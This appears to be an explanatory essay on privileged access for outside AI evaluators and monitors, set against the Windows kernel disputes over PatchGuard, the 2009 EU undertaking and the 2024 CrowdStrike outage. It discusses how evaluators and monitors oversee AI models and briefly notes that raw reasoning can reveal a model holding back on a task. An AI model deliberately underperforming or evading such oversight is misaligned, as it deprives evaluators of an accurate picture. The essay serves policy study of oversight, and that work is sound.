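# Privileged access to AI platforms for outside evaluators and monitors

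## What privileged access means in an operating system and in an AI company

Privileged access is access to a computer system beyond what an ordinary user or customer gets. Makers of antivirus and other security software have long sought it on Windows and macOS, because attacks can happen in parts of a machine that ordinary programs cannot reach. Organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities now ask AI companies for similar access to models without the usual safeguards, training records and internal systems. In both settings one company, the platform owner, controls the operating system or the model and decides who gets privileged access to it.

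Operating systems and AI companies face much the same difficulty. A security program can stop only the attacks it can detect, and someone testing a model can report only the faults that the available evidence reveals. But any access broad enough to supply that evidence is also a weak point. A defect in the outsider's software can crash the machine. A careless outsider can leak confidential information, a dishonest one can spy, and anyone who steals the outsider's password gets the same access. Security companies, regulators and courts have argued for twenty years about how much access outsiders should have to Windows and macOS. The argument over AI models is much newer and has fewer settled rules.

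### Inside an operating system

Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* describes the two modes that a processor running Windows switches between. Ordinary applications, such as a browser or a word processor, run in user mode. Windows gives each of them a private range of memory addresses, so one application cannot alter another's data, and the rest of the machine keeps running if one crashes. The core of the operating system, the kernel, runs in kernel mode, where all code shares a single range of addresses and components are not isolated from one another. Kernel code that writes to the wrong address can corrupt the operating system's own data, and if kernel code crashes, the whole machine crashes.

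Outside companies get their code into the kernel by writing drivers, which are programs that extend the operating system, for example to run a piece of hardware. Some drivers run in user mode, outside the kernel, and Microsoft's *Types of windows drivers* gives printer drivers as an example. Kernel-mode drivers are typically arranged in layers, and the higher ones take data from applications, filter it and pass it down. A security company can add its own driver to these layers and inspect each file as it passes through.

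A less intrusive form of access is an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program may make of another, with a defined form for the answers. For example, a program opens a file by sending Windows a request through an API, without accessing the disk directly. Drivers use APIs too, but a kernel driver's author has a great deal of freedom once the driver is running, whereas a user-mode program that depends on an API gets only what the platform owner chose to include in the answer.

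Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* explains why antivirus companies wanted to run in the kernel despite the damage a mistake there can do. Microsoft published it after a faulty driver from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world in 2024. Some malicious software loads before any user-mode application, and Windows lets specially marked antivirus drivers start early enough to catch it. Windows also notifies kernel drivers when a program starts or a file changes, and lets them block the action. Kernel drivers are harder to switch off than ordinary programs, which an attacker with administrator rights could simply close. Speed is another reason when network traffic is heavy, though Microsoft thinks much of that work could move out of the kernel.

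Microsoft has a commercial interest here, since it owns Windows and also sells security software for it. But its own security products also use kernel drivers, which is fair evidence that the advantages are real. Microsoft says kernel access also reduces resilience, because kernel code cannot fail and restart the way an application can. It therefore recommends a split design, with a small sensor in the kernel that collects data and enforces decisions, while the bulkier work of reading updates and parsing content happens in user mode, where the system can survive a crash.

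### Inside an AI company

Customers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI send text to the company's servers through a chat page or an API and get text back. The model and almost everything else stay inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, lists more than thirty things an auditor might ask for, from the ability to query the model to board minutes and casual conversations with employees.

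The public interface is the outermost layer. Behind it, the company has versions of the same model with lowered safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators want these versions because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have explained, for example, how to make a nerve agent.

Privileged access can also include the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which current models work through a problem before they answer. Companies withhold the raw version. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers get either a summary or nothing. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a similar practice for ChatGPT and the company's API, where a second model writes the summary and blocks harmful content. The raw text can help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from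 one that is declining or holding back.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Researchers examine them for traces of what the model represents internally, such as whether a statement is a lie. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at different points during training, so a series of them can show when an ability or unwanted behavior first appeared.

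Some of the information an outsider might want is held outside the model. Training data shows what the model could have learned, and usage logs show what it did once people were using it. Staff can say whether the company followed its own safety procedure or skipped it in the week before a launch, which no test of the model would reveal.

Evaluators describe how much access they had with three labels borrowed from software testing. Black-box access means seeing only a model's outputs. Grey-box access means also seeing some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access means seeing the weights, the internal computations and the records of development. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) did much to popularize these labels in AI, although it puts development records under a separate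 label, "outside-the-box" access.

Researchers draw the line between black-box and grey-box access in different places. Brundage and colleagues count raw reasoning text as grey-box, as do Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as black-box. This difference affects comparisons between companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning in early 2026. That access could be classified as either grey-box or black-box, depending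 on the scheme. Grey-box seems the better label for the raw text, since Anthropic and OpenAI both treat it as something to keep from customers.

Depth of access is also separate from privilege. An evaluator who queries a helpful-only model sees only its outputs, so the access is black-box, but it is still privileged because ordinary customers cannot get it.

Casper and colleagues stress the limits of black-box access, in which a tester can submit inputs and see only the outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to try, and a tester who cannot separate the model from the filters around it cannot tell which of them stopped a harmful answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages. Black-box results reflect how the system actually behaves, and the method avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper treats black-box access as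 the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so the two works are closer than their emphasis implies.

### Evaluators and monitors, raw and mediated access

An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests a model or assesses the developer's safety claims, usually for a limited period. An outside monitor is a tool or organisation, also separate from the developer, that watches an AI system continuously while it runs. Brundage and colleagues want both, because an audit finding can go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They would have auditors periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, and use continuous automated checks for things that change quickly, such as the API's behaviour.

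The distinction between monitors and evaluators limits how far the history of antivirus software can guide AI policy. A security product on a laptop is a monitor that runs all day and has to act within moments, and much of the argument for giving it kernel access rests on those requirements. The outsiders who have gained access to AI companies so far are mostly evaluators, who can often wait a day for an answer and seldom need to block anything, so the same argument may not apply to them.

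Raw access is direct access to the protected core, which is the kernel in an operating system and the weights and internal systems in an AI company. Mediated access goes through an interface that the platform owner builds to expose only chosen signals. Windows has such interfaces for security tools, including the Antimalware Scan Interface, which lets a user-mode program see certain events without kernel code of its own. The summarised reasoning that AI customers receive is also a form of mediated access. It illustrates the weakness of mediated access for outsiders, who cannot check what the summarising model left out.

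Mediated access can still be deep. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model, including studying its activations or training it further, but cannot copy the weights. The company's servers run the computations and return the results. This could give the auditor nearly everything that holding the weights would if the company builds a good enough interface, but the company may not treat that as urgent.

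Parity is the rule that outsiders get the same access as the platform owner's competing product or safety staff. On Windows, this means security companies get the same access as Microsoft's security software. AI companies do not usually sell a competing evaluation service, so outside evaluators and monitors get the same access as the internal safety team. Parity does not specify how much access that is. Microsoft could comply by letting every security company into the kernel, or by moving its own product out along with everyone else's. If an AI company's safety staff have very little access, outsiders could have full parity and still see very little.

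People with the same permissions can also have different amounts of time to use them. Charnock and colleagues treat the length of an evaluation as a separate dimension of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. They note that Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Employees with the same permissions would have had far longer.

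### Four issues in every dispute

Disputes over privileged access, whether to a kernel or to a model, are about what the outsider can find, who controls that access, who bears the consequences when something goes wrong, and what new danger the access creates.

The case for privileged access depends on what outsiders can find only with it. For a kernel driver, that means attacks a user-mode program would miss, and for access to activations, it means faults that questioning the model would not reveal. Platform owners tend to say that privileged access adds little. Outsiders answer that nobody can measure how much it adds without having had it.

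A company that grants privileged access also controls the terms of that access. Microsoft tests drivers before signing them, and it lets members of its industry forum for security vendors start their drivers early. AI companies can also control what evaluators publish. A company may hold a redaction right, meaning a contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's public report. The four companies in METR's 2026 exercise could withhold non-public information from publication, and each could have left partway through without public notice, though none had the right to approve the final report. Even an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company on company equipment, is subject to the company's terms.

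A failure often harms someone who had no say in the access. When a kernel driver crashes a machine, the person who cannot work that day wrote neither the driver nor Windows. With AI, a leak of weights harms the developer first, while a danger that evaluators missed for want of access harms the public, which is not party to any of the contracts. Hurel and colleagues recommend settling some of this beforehand, with duties to report breaches and destroy data and with liability waivers for good-faith research, though a waiver only moves the loss to someone else. Even when nothing fails, the company spends staff time supervising outside evaluators and monitors.

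Hurel and colleagues sort the new dangers into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Plain querying is near the bottom of their scale but still carries some risk, because a patient adversary can use a model's answers to train an imitation. Hurel and colleagues, whose study Google supported, concede that their ratings are indicative and that some of the threats are hypothetical. Exposure, however, has already happened. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

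Several of the proposed precautions depend on an end date: credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for closing accounts, and a clause that terminates access. These suit an evaluator who leaves after three weeks, but an outside monitor's connection stays open for as long as the system runs.

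## The 2006 dispute over the Windows Vista kernel

In 2006 Microsoft was in a dispute with two of the largest antivirus companies, Symantec and McAfee, over what their products could do inside the kernel. Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista, and the 64-bit version stopped other companies' software from altering the kernel, which some Symantec and McAfee products routinely did. The two companies took their complaint to the newspapers and to the European Commission, the European Union's competition authority, which had ruled in 2004 that Microsoft had abused its Windows monopoly.

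### What PatchGuard blocked

When a program sends Windows a request that only the kernel can carry out, such as starting another program, Windows looks up the request in the system service table. This table holds the memory address of the kernel code that handles each kind of request. According to Microsoft's *Kernel patch protection*, an FAQ for software developers, a driver can replace one of these addresses with the address of its own code. Every request of that kind then goes first to the driver, which can record, change or block it. Programmers call this hooking the table, or patching the kernel (unrelated to the patches that fix bugs).

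The technique was already at least a decade old. *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* (Seltzer, 2006) quoted Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert whom Microsoft had hired by then, describing how he and a colleague used it in a 1996 monitoring tool. Security companies came to rely on it for host intrusion prevention. Ordinary antivirus software examines a file before it runs, while intrusion prevention software monitors a running program and blocks dangerous actions, so it may stop malware that nobody has catalogued. Hooks let the software monitor each request as the program made it.

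Rootkits, malicious programs built to hide themselves or other malware, used the same hooks. A rootkit that intercepts requests to list the files in a folder can leave its own files off the list.

PatchGuard, formally Kernel Patch Protection, checks the system service table, two tables that the processor relies on, and the kernel's code for unauthorised changes, and halts the machine if it finds one. It exempts no company, and nobody can switch it off, although it stays inactive while a developer has a kernel debugger attached.

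Microsoft had included the feature before Vista, in 64-bit versions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, since May 2005. *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published* (Cherry, 2007) attributes the lack of early complaints to how few people ran those versions. Microsoft never added the feature to the 32-bit versions, which nearly everyone used. Its *Kernel patch protection for x64-based operating systems* explains that too much existing 32-bit software patched the kernel and would have broken, whereas 64-bit Windows needed new drivers anyway.

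Under PatchGuard, security companies could still load their own drivers into the kernel, inspect files and network traffic, and get notice of changes to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. They could no longer rewrite Microsoft's part of the kernel while it was running. Both sides tended to blur this distinction by talking about "access to the kernel" as if it were one thing.

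### Whether the vendors needed an exception

McAfee's chief executive, George Samenuk, made the broadest claim in an open letter, reprinted in Softpedia's *Dear computer users around the world* (2006). He wrote that full access to Windows had let security products see and respond to threats, and that Microsoft was now taking that access away. He argued that hackers had already got into the kernel and would continue to do so despite PatchGuard, so it would keep out only the companies protecting customers.

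The loss was real but much narrower than Samenuk's letter suggested. For *What PatchGuard Really Breaks*, Seltzer (2006) talked to Microsoft and several affected vendors and found that firewalls and conventional antivirus software worked as before. Only intrusion prevention suffered, and only on 64-bit Windows, which had a tiny share of desktops. The letter never mentioned that 32-bit Vista was unaffected. But Seltzer found no documented way for the affected products to perform their key functions, and thought Microsoft should have foreseen this.

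Two other antivirus companies, Kaspersky and Sophos, sided with Microsoft. In CRN's *Sophos Takes Microsoft's Side In Vista PatchGuard Spat*, a Sophos analyst said the company's intrusion prevention needed no hooks because it analysed a program's code for signs of malicious intent before letting it run. This is a weaker rebuttal than it appears, because the analyst conceded that Sophos meant something different by "intrusion prevention", and judging code in advance does not replace watching what it does when it runs. Sophos also competed with Symantec and McAfee, and stood to gain if they struggled with Vista.

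Symantec asked for less than McAfee's letter implied. It wanted a certification scheme that would let approved vendors get past PatchGuard through defined interfaces, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Caves on Vista Security*. A Symantec spokesman, Cris Paden, said the company did not want Microsoft to remove PatchGuard.

Microsoft refused. Scott Field, an architect of Windows kernel security, argued in *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* that Windows had no reliable way to distinguish "known good" software from malicious software, and that an attacker could bundle a trusted product with malware to bypass the protection. The argument was not entirely convincing, since 64-bit Vista already required a digital signature on every kernel driver and so had some means of identifying who had written it.

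Microsoft made a better argument in its FAQ, which was that even if Windows could identify trusted vendors perfectly, their patches would still cause crashes and give attackers more code to exploit. Two later reports supported this. An advisory on the Openwall (2007) mailing-list archive reported that Kaspersky's security suite hooked many kernel functions and, in at least nine cases, failed to check the input properly, so an ordinary program could crash the machine. Cisco Talos' *Talos Vulnerability Report* (2016) described a similar fault in the same company's hooks on 32-bit Windows. Kaspersky would presumably have passed any certification scheme. Drivers that use only approved interfaces can also crash Windows, but hooks are riskier because they put untested code in the path of requests from every program on the machine.

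### Whether Microsoft favoured itself

Microsoft began selling its own consumer security product, OneCare, in May 2006, and Symantec implied that Microsoft's products would be able to bypass PatchGuard. Field denied this, writing that PatchGuard applied equally to Microsoft's security products, which had only the interfaces available to any other vendor. Symantec and McAfee offered no example of Microsoft breaking this parity.

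Parity hardly hurt Microsoft, though. According to IT World Canada, analysts at Gartner, a market research firm, pointed out that Microsoft did not sell intrusion prevention. So the rule took a feature away from Microsoft's rivals that OneCare did not have. Microsoft also decided which interfaces would exist and when, so a rival that needed a new one had to ask a competitor for it. In a speech covered by The Register (2007), Symantec's chief executive, John Thompson, compared this to letting the company that keeps your books audit them. Seltzer thought the vendors had a conflict of interest too, because a more secure Windows would leave them with less to sell.

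Gartner's John Pescatore took a position between the two. In a research note quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Stands Firm On PatchGuard*, Pescatore agreed that every operating system should protect its kernel, but disagreed with shutting everyone out. Courts and regulators had repeatedly found that Microsoft broke antitrust law with Windows, and it now sold security software, so Pescatore thought it was obliged not to disadvantage competitors. In Pescatore's view, Microsoft should have involved them early and agreed on a way for trusted products to use hooks. The argument about process seems right, but the Kaspersky bugs exposed a weakness in the remedy, since trusted companies also write bad hooks.

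### The quarrel over the Security Center

A separate complaint, unrelated to the kernel, concerned the Windows Security Center, a dashboard that warns users of problems such as a disabled firewall or an expired antivirus subscription. Symantec's Norton products had their own dashboard and switched Microsoft's off on Windows XP, and Symantec wanted to do the same on Vista. Paden compared having both to driving with two sets of gauges. Ben Fathi, who ran Microsoft's security technology unit, replied that the larger vendors did not want customers to see rival products, according to Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006).

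Microsoft compromised by letting a rival dashboard signal that it would handle a particular warning, which the Security Center would then not show. If the user removed the rival product, Microsoft's warnings would resume. Vendors had asked to hide the Security Center altogether, but Microsoft let them suppress only duplicate warnings. Pescatore, who had sympathised with them over the kernel, called their complaint about the Security Center overblown.

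### From the Commission's warnings to Service Pack 1

The Commission had raised concerns about Vista with Microsoft well before the vendors' public campaign. Redmond Channel Partner's *EU Concerned Windows Vista Could Break Antitrust Rules* (2006) reported that the competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, in March 2006 to warn that Vista might break competition law by including functions previously sold separately. The Commission sent Microsoft 79 questions in July, and Microsoft answered them in August.

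By September the argument was public. Microsoft warned that it might delay Vista in Europe if it had to alter the security features. In a letter to the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Register's *EU denies Vista vendetta* (2006), Kroes replied that the Commission did not intend to stop Microsoft from improving security and only wanted rival vendors to compete on equal terms. In the last week of September, two Symantec executives travelled to Brussels to brief journalists. Symantec filed no formal complaint, but Redmond Channel Partner's *Symantec to EU* (2006) described going public as a way to pressure Microsoft. McAfee then ran a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*, which Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reported on 3 October.

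Microsoft gave way on 13 October. In the *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006), Microsoft's general counsel says that the Commission had asked in September for changes to search, a document format and security, and that Microsoft had agreed to all of them. The security changes were the Security Center compromise and a promise of new kernel interfaces for security vendors. Smith added that Microsoft would keep the changes whatever the outcome of its court case over the 2004 ruling. The Commission did not approve Vista, and said it would watch the product's effects on the market and examine any complaints.

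Microsoft had promised security vendors documented interfaces, with PatchGuard left on for everyone. On the day of the announcement, Adrien Robinson, a director in its security unit, told Evers (2006), in *Security firms skeptical about Vista shift*, that vendors would not be allowed to modify the kernel or circumvent PatchGuard. Some press reports wrongly described the promise as permission to get past PatchGuard. CDRinfo's *Firms say Microsoft fails to keep EU bargain* (2006), for example, wrongly reports that Microsoft pledged to let security companies "circumvent" it and to restore the kind of kernel access they had in earlier versions of Windows. The misunderstanding was partly Microsoft's fault, because its own statement promised products that could "access the Windows kernel". Fathi later explained, in an interview published as Computerwoche's *Fathi on draft API release for PatchGuard*,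 that Microsoft had always meant access through documented interfaces.

On 16 October Microsoft released the code for the Security Center compromise. Two days later McAfee and Symantec complained that Microsoft was not keeping its promise, and McAfee's spokeswoman said the company had received nothing about PatchGuard. BetaNews' *MS to McAfee* reports that Fathi called the complaints inaccurate and listed what McAfee had received and when, to the minute. But the items on the list concerned the Security Center, and McAfee was right that it had no kernel interfaces. Microsoft had not promised them so soon, though, since Robinson had warned on 13 October that they might not be ready before Vista shipped.

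Microsoft published a draft of the kernel interfaces in December 2006 and took comments from vendors until the end of January, the month Vista reached consumers. Fathi said vendors expected the first set to give them most of what they wanted, though that is Microsoft's account of their opinion. Microsoft updated PatchGuard itself in August 2007, while it was still building the interfaces. It released the finished interfaces in early 2008 with Service Pack 1, the first big update to Vista. According to Microsoft's *Notable Changes in Windows Vista Service Pack 1*, they let security products work alongside PatchGuard "without disabling or weakening" it.

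For about a year, Microsoft supported no method of providing full intrusion prevention on 64-bit Vista. Because of this, Gartner's Neil MacDonald advised companies without a suitable security product to delay moving to 64-bit Vista, as iTnews' *Microsoft to test security firms' patience until 2008* reported.

### How the two sides' claims held up

The evidence on security favours Microsoft, and some of the best of it comes from the company's opponents. *Assessment of Windows Vista Kernel-Mode Security*, by the Symantec researcher Matthew Conover, found that Vista's kernel changes as a whole had brought a "dramatic reduction" in the opportunities for attack, but also found weaknesses that malware could use. McAfee (2014) reported that new rootkits had been declining since mid-2011 and had just reached their lowest quarterly number since 2008. It thought 64-bit processors and operating systems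 were the likely cause. TechCentral.ie's *Rootkit onslaught to target 64-bit systems* reported that McAfee's researchers named PatchGuard and compulsory driver signing among the defences responsible.

These figures cannot separate PatchGuard's effect from that of driver signing, and McAfee presented its explanation only as probable. Samenuk was also right that attackers would get through. One security company, Authentium, announced a way around PatchGuard in 2006, and by 2014 McAfee was warning that criminals had learned to evade the 64-bit defences and that rootkits would return. But the increase it had just recorded came from a single family of 32-bit malware, which PatchGuard does not cover. McAfee's researchers believed that PatchGuard had made attacks harder, even though attackers sometimes beat it.

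Ken Johnson, a specialist in the Windows kernel, doubted that PatchGuard was a security measure. According to OSNews's summary of his analysis, PatchGuard protects too few structures for that, and its real purpose is to stop software vendors from making Windows unstable. If Johnson was right, PatchGuard was aimed mainly at companies like Symantec and McAfee, as they suspected, but the Kaspersky crashes suggest that Microsoft had a reason to target them.

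The vendors had a stronger argument on competition, mainly because of Microsoft's delay. Symantec said it had been asking for interfaces for well over a year before the October promise, and Pescatore told eWeek that Microsoft's partners had been asking for as long as two years. Microsoft acted only after the Commission intervened. Seltzer thought Microsoft had more likely kept putting other work first than stalled to help its own products, but the effect on rivals with products to ship was much the same in either case.

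There is less evidence that PatchGuard won Microsoft any customers. Symantec described OneCare's effect on its sales as "a blip on the radar". Gartner named Microsoft a leader in security software for PCs and other devices in 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), but too much else changed in the intervening twenty years to trace that position to the 2006 dispute.

The Commission never ruled on PatchGuard, so the dispute did not establish whether a platform owner has a legal duty to give rivals access to the kernel. A critic of an "open access" requirement warned in an essay from the Technology Policy Institute (2006) that such a requirement would turn Microsoft into a regulated public utility and do great harm to innovation. The vendors got an informal bargain, in which Microsoft designed the interfaces and set the delivery date. Microsoft did not give the Commission a formal written promise about access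 for security companies until 2009.

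## What Microsoft promised the European Commission in 2009

The 2009 promise settled a dispute that was mostly about servers, office documents and web browsers. Security software came up late in the dispute and got a single paragraph. Fifteen years later, Microsoft cited that promise to explain why a CrowdStrike driver had been able to crash Windows.

### The 2004 decision

In March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its Windows monopoly by bundling its media player with Windows and by withholding information from makers of rival software for the servers that let an office share files and printers. Sun Microsystems, one of those rivals, wanted its servers to fit into a network of Windows PCs as smoothly as Microsoft's did, so it needed the protocols, the rules the machines use to exchange messages.

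According to the European Commission's official summary, *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007), Microsoft had to disclose the specifications of those protocols to any company that wanted to build a competing product. It had to offer reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and to disclose each protocol as soon as it had a stable version working in its own products. It did not have to disclose the Windows source code. The decision also included an early parity rule for media players, which barred Microsoft from favouring its own player through "selective access to Windows APIs".

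Microsoft went to court, and in September 2007 the Court of First Instance (2007), then the EU's second-highest court, upheld the order on protocols and agreed that rivals' servers had to work with Windows "on an equal footing" with Microsoft's. But it struck out the provision for a monitoring trustee, an outside expert paid by Microsoft who would have checked compliance with access to the company's documents, premises, employees and source code. The trustee could have acted on requests from third parties, and the job had no end date. The court held that the Commission had no power to impose this arrangement.

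### How the undertaking came about

The Commission opened two more investigations in January 2008. One followed a complaint by Opera, a Norwegian browser maker, that Microsoft bundled Internet Explorer with Windows. The other followed a complaint by the European Committee for Interoperable Systems (ECIS), a lobby group backed by IBM, Oracle and other competitors. eWeek's *EU Launches Two New Microsoft Investigations* listed the Office suite, some server products and .NET (Microsoft's framework for building programs) as subjects of the ECIS complaint, but not security software.

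Microsoft published draft proposals to settle both matters in July 2009, and the Commission collected comments in August. By October Microsoft had agreed to about 20 changes, which its general counsel, Brad Smith, summarised in *Statement Microsoft Welcomes European Commission Market Testing Announcement* (2009). One change, made in response to "security software vendor feedback", was to disclose certain interfaces that Microsoft's own security products used. The security clause was apparently added late, because vendors had commented on a settlement of other companies' complaints.

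On 16 December 2009 Microsoft and the Commission concluded the settlement in two documents with very different legal force. The Commission adopted the browser commitments in a formal decision. If Microsoft broke them, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without having to prove that it had violated competition law. Microsoft made its interoperability promises in an undertaking that it published on its website. The Commission welcomed the undertaking but described it as "informal vis-à-vis the Commission" in a press release reproduced in the Society for Computers and Law's *Microsoft and EU Commission Latest* (2009). Commissioner Kroes used nearly the same words in a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Commission drops Microsoft Commission case after further browser ballot assurances* (2009).

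So the Commission could not fine Microsoft simply for breaking the promise about security software. It would have had to prove an abuse of dominance, either in the interoperability investigation, which was still open, or in a new one. ECIS withdrew its complaint the following June (The Register, *Microsoft legal foes withdraw EU complaint*, 2010), though its lawyer said the group would keep watching Microsoft.

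The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated Interoperability Cybersecurity The Fateful Tradeoff Underlying the CrowdStrike Incident* (2024) calls Microsoft's 2009 undertaking voluntary. It was voluntary in form, but Microsoft gave it to settle an open investigation by the European Commission, which had already fined the company €497 million. The essay also says that Microsoft opened up a soon-to-be-launched Vista in 2009, but Vista had been on sale for almost three years by then. The essay seems to conflate the 2009 undertaking with the 2006 bargain over kernel interfaces.

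Other companies were supposed to enforce Microsoft's promises. The Register read the October draft as an attempt to keep the Commission out of future disputes of this kind. In the final text, Microsoft (2009) offered warranties that its technical information was complete and accurate, and let companies that signed its agreements enforce them in court or through arbitration.

This route looks weak for a security company. The warranties cover "Interoperability Information", which the undertaking defines as protocols, file formats and a few document standards. The security clause concerns APIs, which are not in that definition. The paragraph on private enforcement applies to "the agreements provided for herein", meaning contracts such as the warranties and licences, not to the undertaking as a whole. If Microsoft had refused an antivirus company an interface, the company might have had no contract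 to sue on.

The undertaking had no fixed end date, but Microsoft could terminate it with a year's notice, though not before 16 December 2019. By the time of the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft had been free to end it for four and a half years. Its complaint in 2024 makes sense only if it had chosen not to.

### The clause on security software

Microsoft promises in paragraph 42, the only paragraph in Section C of the undertaking, that the Windows APIs "called on by Microsoft Security Software Products" will be "documented and available for use" by other companies' security software.

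The clause covers an interface only if it is "called on by" one of Microsoft's own security products. The undertaking names Microsoft Security Essentials, a free antivirus program, and Forefront Endpoint Protection 2010, a product for businesses, and also includes their successors. Windows Defender replaced Security Essentials in Windows 8, so it is almost certainly a successor. The clause does not cover an interface that only other parts of Windows use, even if it would be useful to an antivirus company.

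The definition of an API is broad enough to include callbacks, in which a program gives Windows the address of some code and Windows runs that code when a certain event occurs. Kernel drivers use callbacks to learn that a program is starting. The clause therefore covers the kernel interfaces that Microsoft's security products use, on every version of Windows from XP and Server 2003 onwards. But neither the clause nor the definitions it relies on contain the word "kernel", and Microsoft did not promise to keep any particular interface.

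Microsoft must make the interfaces available "on an ongoing basis", so the duty changes as its products change. It must also do so "in a Timely Manner", defined as when it first gives outsiders a reasonably stable test version of the Windows release concerned. This helps rivals, who would otherwise learn of an interface when Microsoft's finished product was already using it. But Microsoft's own developers can still have a head start of months, because they may work with an interface long before the first public test version.

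Microsoft normally has to publish the interface documentation on its website for programmers, unless open publication "would create security risks". For example, Windows presumably has some way for a newly installed antivirus product to switch Defender off, and malware authors could use the instructions to do the same. In such cases Microsoft may keep the documentation private, but it must still give security vendors access, under a free licence and on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

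### The claim of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Macs kept working, and Apple had told developers in 2020 that it was ending their access to the macOS kernel. A Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft could not legally restrict access to Windows in the same way because of its understanding with the Commission. *Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown* quotes the *Journal* as saying that Microsoft agreed in 2009 to give security companies "the same level of access to Windows that Microsoft gets". That wording is the newspaper's, and the spokesman may have been more careful.

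This description of the clause is roughly right if "Microsoft" means Microsoft's security products and not the company as a whole. It does not follow that Microsoft had to give anyone kernel access.

Some of the coverage relied on a different part of the undertaking. Computer Weekly's *Why is CrowdStrike allowed to run in the Windows kernel?* traced CrowdStrike's access to the general principle at the top, that outsiders can use "the same Interoperability Information on an equal footing" with Microsoft's products. "Interoperability Information" is the defined term for protocols and file formats. The principle gives nobody a right to a kernel interface, though a lawyer could use it to support a generous reading of paragraph 42, because it guides the reading of everything below it.

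### If Defender left the kernel

Suppose Microsoft rebuilds Defender to run entirely in user mode. Microsoft adds an interface to Windows that reports when programs start and files change, and lets a security product block either. Defender uses this interface and has no deeper access to Windows. Microsoft documents the interface, opens it to all security vendors with the first public test version, and later stops loading other companies' security drivers into the kernel.

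The clause covers only the interfaces that Defender calls. Defender now calls the new interface, which Microsoft's rivals also have. It no longer calls the old kernel interfaces, so Microsoft may close them without breaching the clause, even if CrowdStrike's product becomes worse as a result.

If Defender kept one small driver in the kernel while everyone else had to leave, Microsoft would be in breach, however good the new interface was. Microsoft must make the kernel interfaces that the driver calls available to its rivals too. This scenario is realistic because the split design that Microsoft recommended after the outage would leave Defender with such a driver.

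The question gets harder if Microsoft moves that driver's work into Windows itself. Microsoft could then argue that the operating system, rather than any security product, was using the kernel interfaces. If Windows passed everything it collected through the shared interface, rivals would get what Defender got and would have little to complain about. But if the built-in part also detected and blocked malware in ways they could not match, they would say that Microsoft had only relabelled a piece of Defender. The text supports Microsoft's argument, but it also supports theirs, since they could point to the word "successors" in the definition of Microsoft's security products and to Microsoft's promise not to "circumvent" its commitments.

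A change that complied with the clause could still break other laws. In 2004 the Commission faulted Microsoft partly for cutting off information it used to supply, and security vendors who lost their kernel access could make a similar complaint. Windows is now also subject to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms, which has its own interoperability rules.

### The Commission's reply and the case for Microsoft

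The Commission rejected Microsoft's account within days. Its spokesperson, quoted in *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage* (Armangau, 2024), replied that Microsoft was "free to decide on its business model" and could adapt its security infrastructure to threats, as long as it complied with EU competition law. Crofts and Hirst (2024) reported that the EU's top competition enforcer took the same position in September. The text supports the Commission on this narrow point, since Microsoft could have closed the kernel to all security software, including Defender, without breaking paragraph 42.

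The Commission's supporting arguments were weaker. The spokesperson noted that the outage extended beyond the EU, but so does paragraph 42, so the outage's worldwide reach is not evidence about its cause. The spokesperson also said that Microsoft had never raised security concerns with the Commission, before or after the outage. That may well be true of the 2009 arrangement, but as a claim about all of Microsoft's dealings with the Commission, it is hard to reconcile with the company's 2006 warning that it might delay Vista in Europe.

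According to Stieffatre's *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout*, the Commission also argued that competition makes computer systems more resilient, because a failure at one supplier does not then affect every customer. The Internet Governance Project put CrowdStrike's share of the market for security products at about 20%, and customers of other vendors were spared. The Commission's argument is a reason to have several security companies, but it has no bearing on whether their code should run in the kernel, because customers would have the same choice of vendors if all of them worked in user mode.

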